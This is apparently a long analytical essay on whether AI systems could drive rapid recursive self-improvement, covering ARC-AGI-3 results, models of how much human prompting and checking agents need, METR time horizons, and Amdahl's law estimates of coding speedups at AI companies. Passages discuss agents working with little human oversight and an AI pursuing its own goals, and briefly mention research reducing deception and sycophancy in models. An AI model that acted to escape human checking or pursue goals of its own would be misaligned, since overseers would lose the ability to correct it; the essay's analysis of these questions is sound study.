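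These results are strong evidence that language models can learn something new within a task, but weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar situations in general. The test games are new to the models, but developers have known the format since March and could train on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Not all models that solve static puzzles well do well on the interactive games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

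### Can a language model become an AGI?

One position is that the first AGI will be a language model with better training, tools and memory, so it is a mistake to contrast the two. The best evidence for this is that language models have passed many of their supposed limits. They went from failing at ARC-AGI-3 to beating people at it within half a year, and they are still language models. Developers have already added long reasoning, tool use and memory to the basic text predictor, and they can add more. Genewein and colleagues think that recent models have made the likely design of an AGI more concrete than ever, though not certain.

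Supporters of this position can also answer the problem of fixed weights. The Legg–Hutter measure applies to an agent that learns throughout its life, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare such an agent with a language model's design and training method together, rather than with one finished model. A company that trains each new model on what the last one did is a slow continual learner. If notes record what is learned in the months between models, the notes and retraining together may be enough for most jobs.

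The opposing view is that today's language models lack some part of intelligence and that scaling them up will not supply it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation. They conclude that the agent has to keep updating that picture from its own experience, and that no amount of training beforehand can replace this.

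Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but curing it would mean changing the learning method. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to random values. They worked with networks far smaller than today's language models, so it is unclear how much the largest models need such a remedy.

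Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, has argued that predicting text is the wrong foundation. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions in an abstract form, without generating every detail. LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of staying correct. The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often find and fix their own errors in much longer work. His argument that models learn too little about the physical world from text is stronger, but it matters less for AI research,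 which takes place mostly on computers.

Chollet's case has changed the most in 2026. According to The Decoder, he argued that scaling models up was no longer enough and that systems must learn to develop solutions to new problems, much as programmers do. GPT-6 Astra now does something close to this. It turned the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game into its own compact notation and, in a setup that let it run code, wrote small programs to plan its moves. Chollet may have been right that this ability was missing, but a language model was able to acquire it.

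In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with the critics that today's models aren't general. He calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) nevertheless agrees with the optimists about the near future and expects superintelligence by 2030, because computers can measure results in AI research, as they can in much of mathematics. A narrow system could therefore become very good at research and then discover the learning methods that a general one needs.

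If Patel is right, an AI would become general by improving itself and would not need to be general to start. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that researchers can measure the missing abilities well enough for an AI to pursue them. One measure he proposes is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra already learns small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do, yet according to Patel it lacks the general ability this measure is supposed to track.

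### What the answer means for speed

If the first AGI is a language model with better memory, it will face the same hardware limits as current models. A longer record of past work slows each token slightly, but it can save much more time by preventing repeated work. On ARC-AGI-3, runs that retained their reasoning took less than a third as long as runs that kept only notes, and they used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved. Here better memory, which is one part of generality, also brings speed, although any language model with the same memory could benefit.

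An AGI that kept changing its weights would cost more to run. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading the same text. More importantly, batching saves money only because many conversations share one set of weights. If every copy had its own complete set, that saving would disappear and a company could run far fewer copies. Developers could avoid most of this cost by giving each copy a small set of extra weights, or by combining what all the copies learn in one shared model.

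LeCun's approach could be faster, because the system would not have to put every thought into words, or slower, if it had to compare many possible plans before each action. Sutton's agents would learn from the consequences of their actions, so even with better chips they would have to wait to find out whether a drug works or a customer comes back.

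## Could an AI do long projects without people prompting and checking it?

The argument's third premise is that a fast, general AI would not need people to prompt it, check its work or send it back for another try. Suppose a researcher gives an agent the goal of making a company's training code faster. The researcher then supplies details missing from the request, such as whether the faster code may give slightly different results. If the agent spends its time on code that hardly affects the program's speed, the researcher redirects it. At the end, the researcher checks that the new code still trains a good model and chooses what the agent should do next.

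Employees get instructions and checks from managers and colleagues, so an AGI that only matched the median person would need them too. But one copy of a model can instruct another or check its work, which takes computing time but no human time. How well this works depends on whether the copies notice different mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 80% of the errors independently, 4% remain, but if both miss the same errors, 20% remain.

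### How human effort grows with the size of a project

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a series of E small decisions, such as what a function should do when its input is empty. Human effort, H, is the total effort people put into specifying what they want, checking the output, correcting mistakes and dividing the project into pieces an agent can handle.

An agent can guess many of a project's decisions from its training. Liang calls the share it cannot guess the project's novelty, written ν (the Greek letter nu). People have to make those decisions, which takes effort ν·E. They also have to verify the output, which grows with the project. Any meaningful check covers at least a fixed share of the output, so verifying it takes effort c_v·E for some constant c_v.

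For corrections, Liang treats mistakes as small random steps away from the intended course. After n steps, the project has typically drifted by about σ√n, where σ is the typical size of one mistake. To keep the drift below a tolerance δ, somebody has to correct the course about every δ²/σ² steps. This interval is the same for short and long projects, so a project twice as long needs twice as many corrections. Liang assumes without a separate derivation that the work of dividing up the project grows in proportion too. The total is

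H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E,

where c_c and c_d are the constants for correcting and dividing.

A better agent reduces the human effort a project takes, but doubling the project's size still doubles that effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and specifying one decision takes one unit of effort. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, and it catches none of its own mistakes. For 1,000 decisions, people spend 300 units on specifying and about 540 on checking and correcting. A better agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, catches 80% of its mistakes and needs less checking. Checking and correcting then take about 60 units, but specifying still takes 300.

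Specifying stays at 300 because Liang gives both agents the same share of novel decisions. In practice, a better agent may also be better at guessing what people want. Liang varies this ability separately and finds that the effort per decision falls from 1.05 units when the agent can infer none of what people want to 0.06 when it infers 99% of it. The same staff could then oversee about seventeen times as much work, but the process would still involve people.

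Liang's boldest prediction is that human effort either grows in proportion to the project or, if all four constants are exactly zero, stops growing.

Reducing human effort may not make projects much faster either. Liang extends the model to teams, whose members must coordinate and integrate their work. With agents that cut the effort per decision tenfold, the best team size drops from 100 people to 18, and total human effort falls about tenfold. But the shortest possible duration falls only from 100 units of time to 55, because each person now produces ten times as much for everyone else to integrate. This result depends on people doing the integration. Agents can already merge code and resolve conflicts between versions, so integration could cause much less delay.

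### How small errors add up

Liang also considers the case in which a single mistake ruins the project. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all E steps succeed with probability p^E. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has only a 36.6% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

People can prevent this by checking the work often enough. For each stretch between checks to succeed with probability at least R, it can be at most log R / log p steps long. The table uses Liang's formulas with R set at 80%.

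| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Steps between checks | Checks in a 10,000-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 | about 455 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 | about 45 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 2,231 | about 4 |

Liang assumes that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same engineering effort. By the formula, each additional nine makes checks ten times rarer, so steady effort would reduce the need for checks exponentially, much faster than the logarithmic fall Liang infers. The number of checks would still be proportional to the length of the project, as Liang says, but four checks in 10,000 steps would cause little delay.

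The formula is also too pessimistic about errors because, like LeCun's argument about generated text, it assumes that the agent never recovers from one. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.2% per step, and it completes 100 steps 82% of the time. However, an agent can only fix the mistakes it notices, and the model in Mollick's test with the literature course was weak at noticing them.

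Liang's evidence from coding agents doesn't show whether the agents struggle with a task because it is novel or because it is long. Agents using 2025 tools solved 65–75% of the problems in a benchmark of mostly short, routine fixes, and 19–21% in one with larger changes across several files. The harder tasks are more novel, but they also have more steps, so accumulating errors could explain much of the gap.

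### Do people have to teach the agent and inspect its work?

Liang's model assumes that an agent does not learn during a task, and Liang considers this the assumption most likely to fail. If an agent applied every answer it got to later decisions, so that its chance of needing help with the t-th decision fell to 1/t, it would need an average of about 7.5 answers for 1,000 decisions and 9.8 for 10,000. If the chance stayed at 30%, it would need an average of 300 and 3,000.

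In March 2026, Liang wrote that no current system learned in this way. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened this claim, because models learned the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them, without changes to their weights. An agent can also write down that small differences in results are acceptable and never ask about them again. The need for help will fall more slowly than 1/t if new kinds of questions keep coming up, as they do in research. Continual learning could make this need fall faster, but notes already provide some of the benefit.

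People have even less need to inspect the output when software can check it. A proof checker can check a million lines without anyone reading them, and a test suite can run after every change. Without such a check, agents are much less reliable. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts can make their answers worse. Almost every new system in their survey therefore bases its corrections on an external signal, such as the result of running the code.

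Liang accepts that software can take over checking but argues that people must still specify what they want, since knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct answer is. This is true of a person's unstated wishes, but a mathematical conjecture specifies the result completely in one line, and an agent can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof. Liang allows for such cases, calling them pure optimisation, where human effort doesn't grow with the project. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

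Few goals are that simple, according to Liang. Someone who gives an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year would probably still object to an app that is barely legal or collapses after six months, and may realise this only when the agent proposes one. AI research includes both kinds of goal. "Make this calculation faster without changing its result" needs little further instruction, whereas "make a better model" doesn't specify which abilities matter or what the developer would give up for them.

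An AI that pursued its own goals would not need anyone to specify them, but Liang leaves this case out of the model. Such an AI would satisfy the third premise in that nobody would have to prompt it, but it would still need a way to check whether its work was correct.

### What people still did in the long projects of 2026

Agents completed several very large projects in 2026 with little human labour. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) and Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

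| Project | Time | What people supplied | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, September | 11 days | One researcher's direction and a platform for coordinating agents | Lean proof checker |
| Repeating the Fermat formalisation, November | 28.7 hours | 60 statements to prove, a sketch of the route, definitions and 47 proved lemmas | Lean proof checker |
| Formalising the classification of finite simple groups, October | 24 days | Direction by Axiom's staff | Proof checker |
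| Translating the Bun software from the Zig language to Rust, July | 11 days | One engineer's supervision | Compiler and tests |

For the September formalisation, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would take 150 days to read the code. Nobody had to read it, because Lean checks the proof. People only need to check that the final statement and its definitions express Fermat's theorem.

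Anthropic describes the agents as working largely autonomously, but they needed a system that people had designed to organise their work. According to Martin, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The researcher then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to work on. The agents therefore did much of what Liang calls dividing the work.

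In November, Anthropic removed the researcher and the platform. A team of 1,000 agents, one of them the leader, coordinated through an ordinary database. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one seventh as long. During the run, the leader received only 19 messages, all automatic, which reminded it of the remaining time and encouraged it to keep going.

This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate a large project for more than a day without human direction. It is weaker evidence that they can plan one, because the 59 intermediate statements on their list gave them the main steps towards the final theorem. The 47 lemmas also reduced their work. Engineers also had to provide suitable hardware. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and someone had to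 stop or restart them.

The classification of finite simple groups is a larger project, with a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents worked on it and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments, so the work involved more than copying a finished proof into another language. Axiom's staff directed the agents throughout, so the project is weaker evidence about unsupervised work than Anthropic's November run.

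The Bun project produced a new version of a program with about 535,000 lines of code. That is almost 49,000 lines for each of the 11 days, too many for one engineer to read carefully. The old program already determined most of how the new one should behave, so few decisions were novel in Liang's sense. The project's automatic checks are also weaker than a proof checker. The Rust compiler rules out certain kinds of error, and tests compare the program's behaviour with what its developers expect, but a fault that no test covers can go undetected by both.

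These projects fit Liang's model well because they are routine work that software can check. The open math problems that AI has solved fit it less well, because nobody could have told the AI what the proofs should look like. For agents working alone, having a reliable way to check the work therefore seems to matter more than whether the work is familiar.

### How long a task can agents complete?

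METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by an AI's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

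A time horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so somebody who already knows the code might need much less time. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. The Fermat formalisation is therefore a less extreme example of a long task than its size suggests, since many agents could prove its intermediate theorems in parallel.

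Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour work year in about 20 months.

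The measurements have become less precise as horizons have grown. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it often had to guess how long people would need for them. In May, before the update, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better measurements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

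The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the times humans took, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

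A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

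An unsupervised project would need far more than 50% reliability. If errors struck at a constant rate, as in the compounding formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes. METR's data suggest that errors are less random than that. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had an even chance of success, it would have succeeded on all six runs for only one task in 64. Its failures apparently came mostly from particular things it could not do, which more attempts or more frequent checks by another copy of the same model would not have fixed.

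### From test tasks to real work

Agents do worse on the tasks that employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He extrapolated 80% horizons for the companies' models from general test scores, and these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. His figures imply 80% horizons of roughly twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

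These numbers probably understate what the models can do, because employees may hand over tasks that are unclear or impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% even on the shortest ones. Still, the gap is so large that test results are a poor guide to how long an agent can work without help in a company. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people grade the whole result than under automatic scoring.

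METR's update includes tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

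Designing tests is a particularly important skill for an AI that is supposed to improve itself without people, because long unsupervised projects need automatic checks and somebody has to create them. A company could let agents work for weeks on a test that people designed, but if the test were badly designed, the agents would make weeks of progress towards the wrong goal.

### Choosing what to work on

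Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a rerun of the test in November with newer models. Two other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

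With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on these scores. Coin flips would match the experts on 55 or more pairs (about 60%) roughly one time in 25. So the rerun is not good evidence that newer models have worse taste, though it gives no sign that taste improves with coding and mathematics. The labels also record only which proposals the experts preferred, and some of those they rejected might have worked better.

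Small differences in taste can matter when a researcher has many options. Suppose a judge compares eight proposals in a three-round knockout, and the best proposal's chance of winning each comparison equals the judge's rate of agreement with experts. The best proposal wins the knockout 22% of the time if that rate is 60%, and 46% of the time if it is 77%. Random guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time.

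AI agents can still do better than experienced researchers when the agents can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

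The agents could have achieved this result even with poor judgment about which ideas to try. Experiments on small models take little compute, so an agent can test many bad ideas and keep the best. The same approach would take far more compute if each idea needed a large training run. The agents also started from faults that researchers had already identified and knew how to measure. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish checking whether research succeeded from the earlier problem of choosing what is worth evaluating, which better checks do not solve.

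## How much of AI development time is programmer time?

The argument's fourth premise is that human programmers are what limits AI progress now. For that to be true, the rest of AI development would have to be held up most of the time until programmers finish their work. That work includes writing code and instructing, correcting and checking the AI systems that now write much of it. AI companies publish only scattered figures on how long each stage of development takes, so any estimate of the programmers' share is rough.

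### From an idea to a released model

Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the work its researchers give to coding agents. Of the six, only building code and datasets is mainly programming, although people also write code to run and analyse experiments.

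Choosing ideas takes judgment more than code. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes researchers looking through data and building intuitions about what might help. When Lambert and colleagues developed a model called Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. Faster coding would have helped only after someone thought of making those examples.

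Once researchers have an idea, they write code to implement it, measure its effect and test it at a larger scale. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish. If a test trains a small model for three days, writing its code faster doesn't shorten those three days. When the result determines what to try next, the next test can't start until the first one ends.

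The main training run is usually a much longer wait. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the main run for its V3 model took just under two months on 2,048 chips. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, most of them due to hardware faults. Engineers can save time during a run by fixing such problems quickly, but they can shorten the computation itself only by finding a more efficient way to train.

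The later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason, may need less computing, but they involve many rounds of collecting data, training and testing. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, where a change that improves one skill can easily damage another.

Companies can also shorten development by training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let developers cut the computing for the main training run about tenfold without losing performance. Epoch argues that OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because it was short of time, and a larger model would have needed a main run lasting months, followed by further training.

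Testing and safety work can take as long as the main training run. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent seven months on further training, testing and safety work before releasing the model in March 2023. Developers can also have to return a model to an earlier stage after testing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks and found failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from these failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

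The last step, public release, matters less for self-improvement. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Such a delay need not slow researchers who are already using the model to develop the next one.

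### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any job in which only one part gets faster.

Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let p be the share that gets faster. If that share becomes s times faster, it takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

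1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose programming takes 40% of development time. If programming becomes ten times faster, total time falls to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original, so development is 1.56 times as fast. Cutting programming time to zero saves only the remaining 0.04, which raises the speedup to 1.67. The table gives the results for other shares.

| Programming's share of the time | Programming 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Free |
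|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of an intelligence explosion, AI that can fully automate research coding makes AI research about five times as fast. A reader who defended a rapid explosion in a reply to Lambert's essay expected it to be about three times as fast. If everything else stayed the same, programming would have to take at least 80% of development time for a fivefold speedup and at least two thirds for a threefold one. Both shares look too high for a process that includes months of training and testing, so speedups this large would require automated coding to change the rest of the work as well.

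Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing how much of total development time is spent waiting for programming, which can differ from programming's share of working hours. Researchers may spend half their hours on code, but if they write it during a training run, finishing sooner doesn't make the run end sooner. Conversely, if a bug stops the main run, each hour spent fixing it delays the whole company by an hour.

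### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code added per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024.

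Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March, it also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

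Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much faster a researcher works if code output rises eightfold. His simplest model treats research output as C^p · N^(1−p), where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and p is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets p at one half, roughly the median guess of the people he asked. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

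This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore also uses a more general model with a parameter σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If an hour of coding becomes s times as productive and researchers divide their time in the best way, their output rises by a factor of

U = (p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1)),

and the amount of code rises by a factor of M = s^σ · U^(1−σ). When σ is zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula for U becomes Amdahl's law. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies for three larger values of σ, with p at one half. (At σ = 1, the general formula gives way to the simple one.)

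| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The researcher speedup hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much of it, which frees most of their time for other work. If it is a good replacement, they have moved most of their time into coding, but their productivity per hour of coding has risen less.

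At σ = 0, nothing can replace the other work that takes up half the researchers' time, so neither research nor useful code could more than double, and the eightfold rise would be impossible. If Anthropic's extra code is as useful as the old code, the simple form of Amdahl's law is therefore the wrong model for its researchers.

The estimate is much more sensitive to p, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa holds fixed. The simple formula gives 2.3 if p is 40% and 1.9 if it is 30%. The estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, the real rise is 4.4-fold and the simple formula gives 2.1.

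Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models do not seem to write code that much longer than earlier models did.

Readers of the analysis made a more serious objection, that much of the new code may do little for research. One thought most of it probably went into products such as Claude Code, where it can win customers without speeding up the next model. Another, who develops software with agents, said his team now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The formula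 then gives a speedup of only 1.6.

Kwa's model partly allows for less useful code, since each extra line adds less than the one before. But it assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. If coding with agents is more fun than designing experiments, or if code is easier to show a manager, researchers may write more than is useful. To settle part of the question, one reader proposed having an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, which would show how much longer AI code really is.

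Kwa concludes that coding agents probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. I find this plausible but would put more weight on values below two, because the objections about length and usefulness compound. AI development would speed up by less than its researchers do, since it also depends on computing power. Kwa takes a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researcher speedup to the power 0.55 when computing power stays fixed. By this rule, researchers who are 2.5 times as fast would make AI development about 1.7 times as fast. METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is more direct evidence, because it does not start from lines of code.

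### When the rest of the work changes too

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers usually take on larger problems. Something similar happens when code becomes easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so without AI nobody would have done them. The fixes were a real gain, but they didn't shorten the development of a model by four years.

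When code takes little effort to write, researchers can also spend less time waiting. They can write a more thorough test that finds a fault before a long run begins, or a program that makes the run more efficient. Coding agents also reduce the time researchers spend waiting for a colleague's help, which is not coding time. OpenAI's researchers used to get help with problems in their experiments at sessions held by other teams. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen as agents have become good at solving these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

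Waiting periods can also overlap. Suppose a researcher needs two days to code an experiment that then runs for three days. Coding takes 40% of the five days, so by Amdahl's law, making it ten times faster cuts the time to each result from five days to 3.2. But a researcher who codes the next experiment while earlier ones run gets a result every two days at the original coding speed and five results a day at the faster speed. That is ten times as many results, although each one still takes 3.2 days.

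The extra results require ten times as many chips, because an average of 15 experiments are running at a time instead of 1.5. The experiments must also be independent. If each one depends on the result of the last, the researcher is back to one result every 3.2 days. Overlap therefore helps most when searching through many separate ideas and least with a long chain of discoveries.

AI can also take over stages other than programming. For several stages, Amdahl's law becomes 1/(p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …), with one term for each stage. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time, other human work 20%, and training and experiments 40%. Making programming ten times faster and the other human work four times faster gives a total speedup of 1/(0.04 + 0.05 + 0.4), or about 2. If more efficient methods also halve the time for training and experiments, the total speedup rises to about 3.4.

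Anthropic has tested how well its models do some of this other work. In one project, AI agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on this and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

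Another test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real research session. Claude models proposed a next step without seeing what happened later, and a separate copy of Claude that could see what happened judged the proposals. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time. So the models are already useful as a second opinion, but replacing the researcher's judgment with theirs would often make the research worse.

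People may also become the slowest part of a stage that AI has sped up. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because engineers cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change. A test on past incidents on the company's website found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they caused harm. This removes some of the reviewers' work, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed the other two thirds.

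The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of work today, in which agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Programmers now spend a smaller share of their time typing code and a larger share instructing agents and checking their work.

### Delays that companies choose

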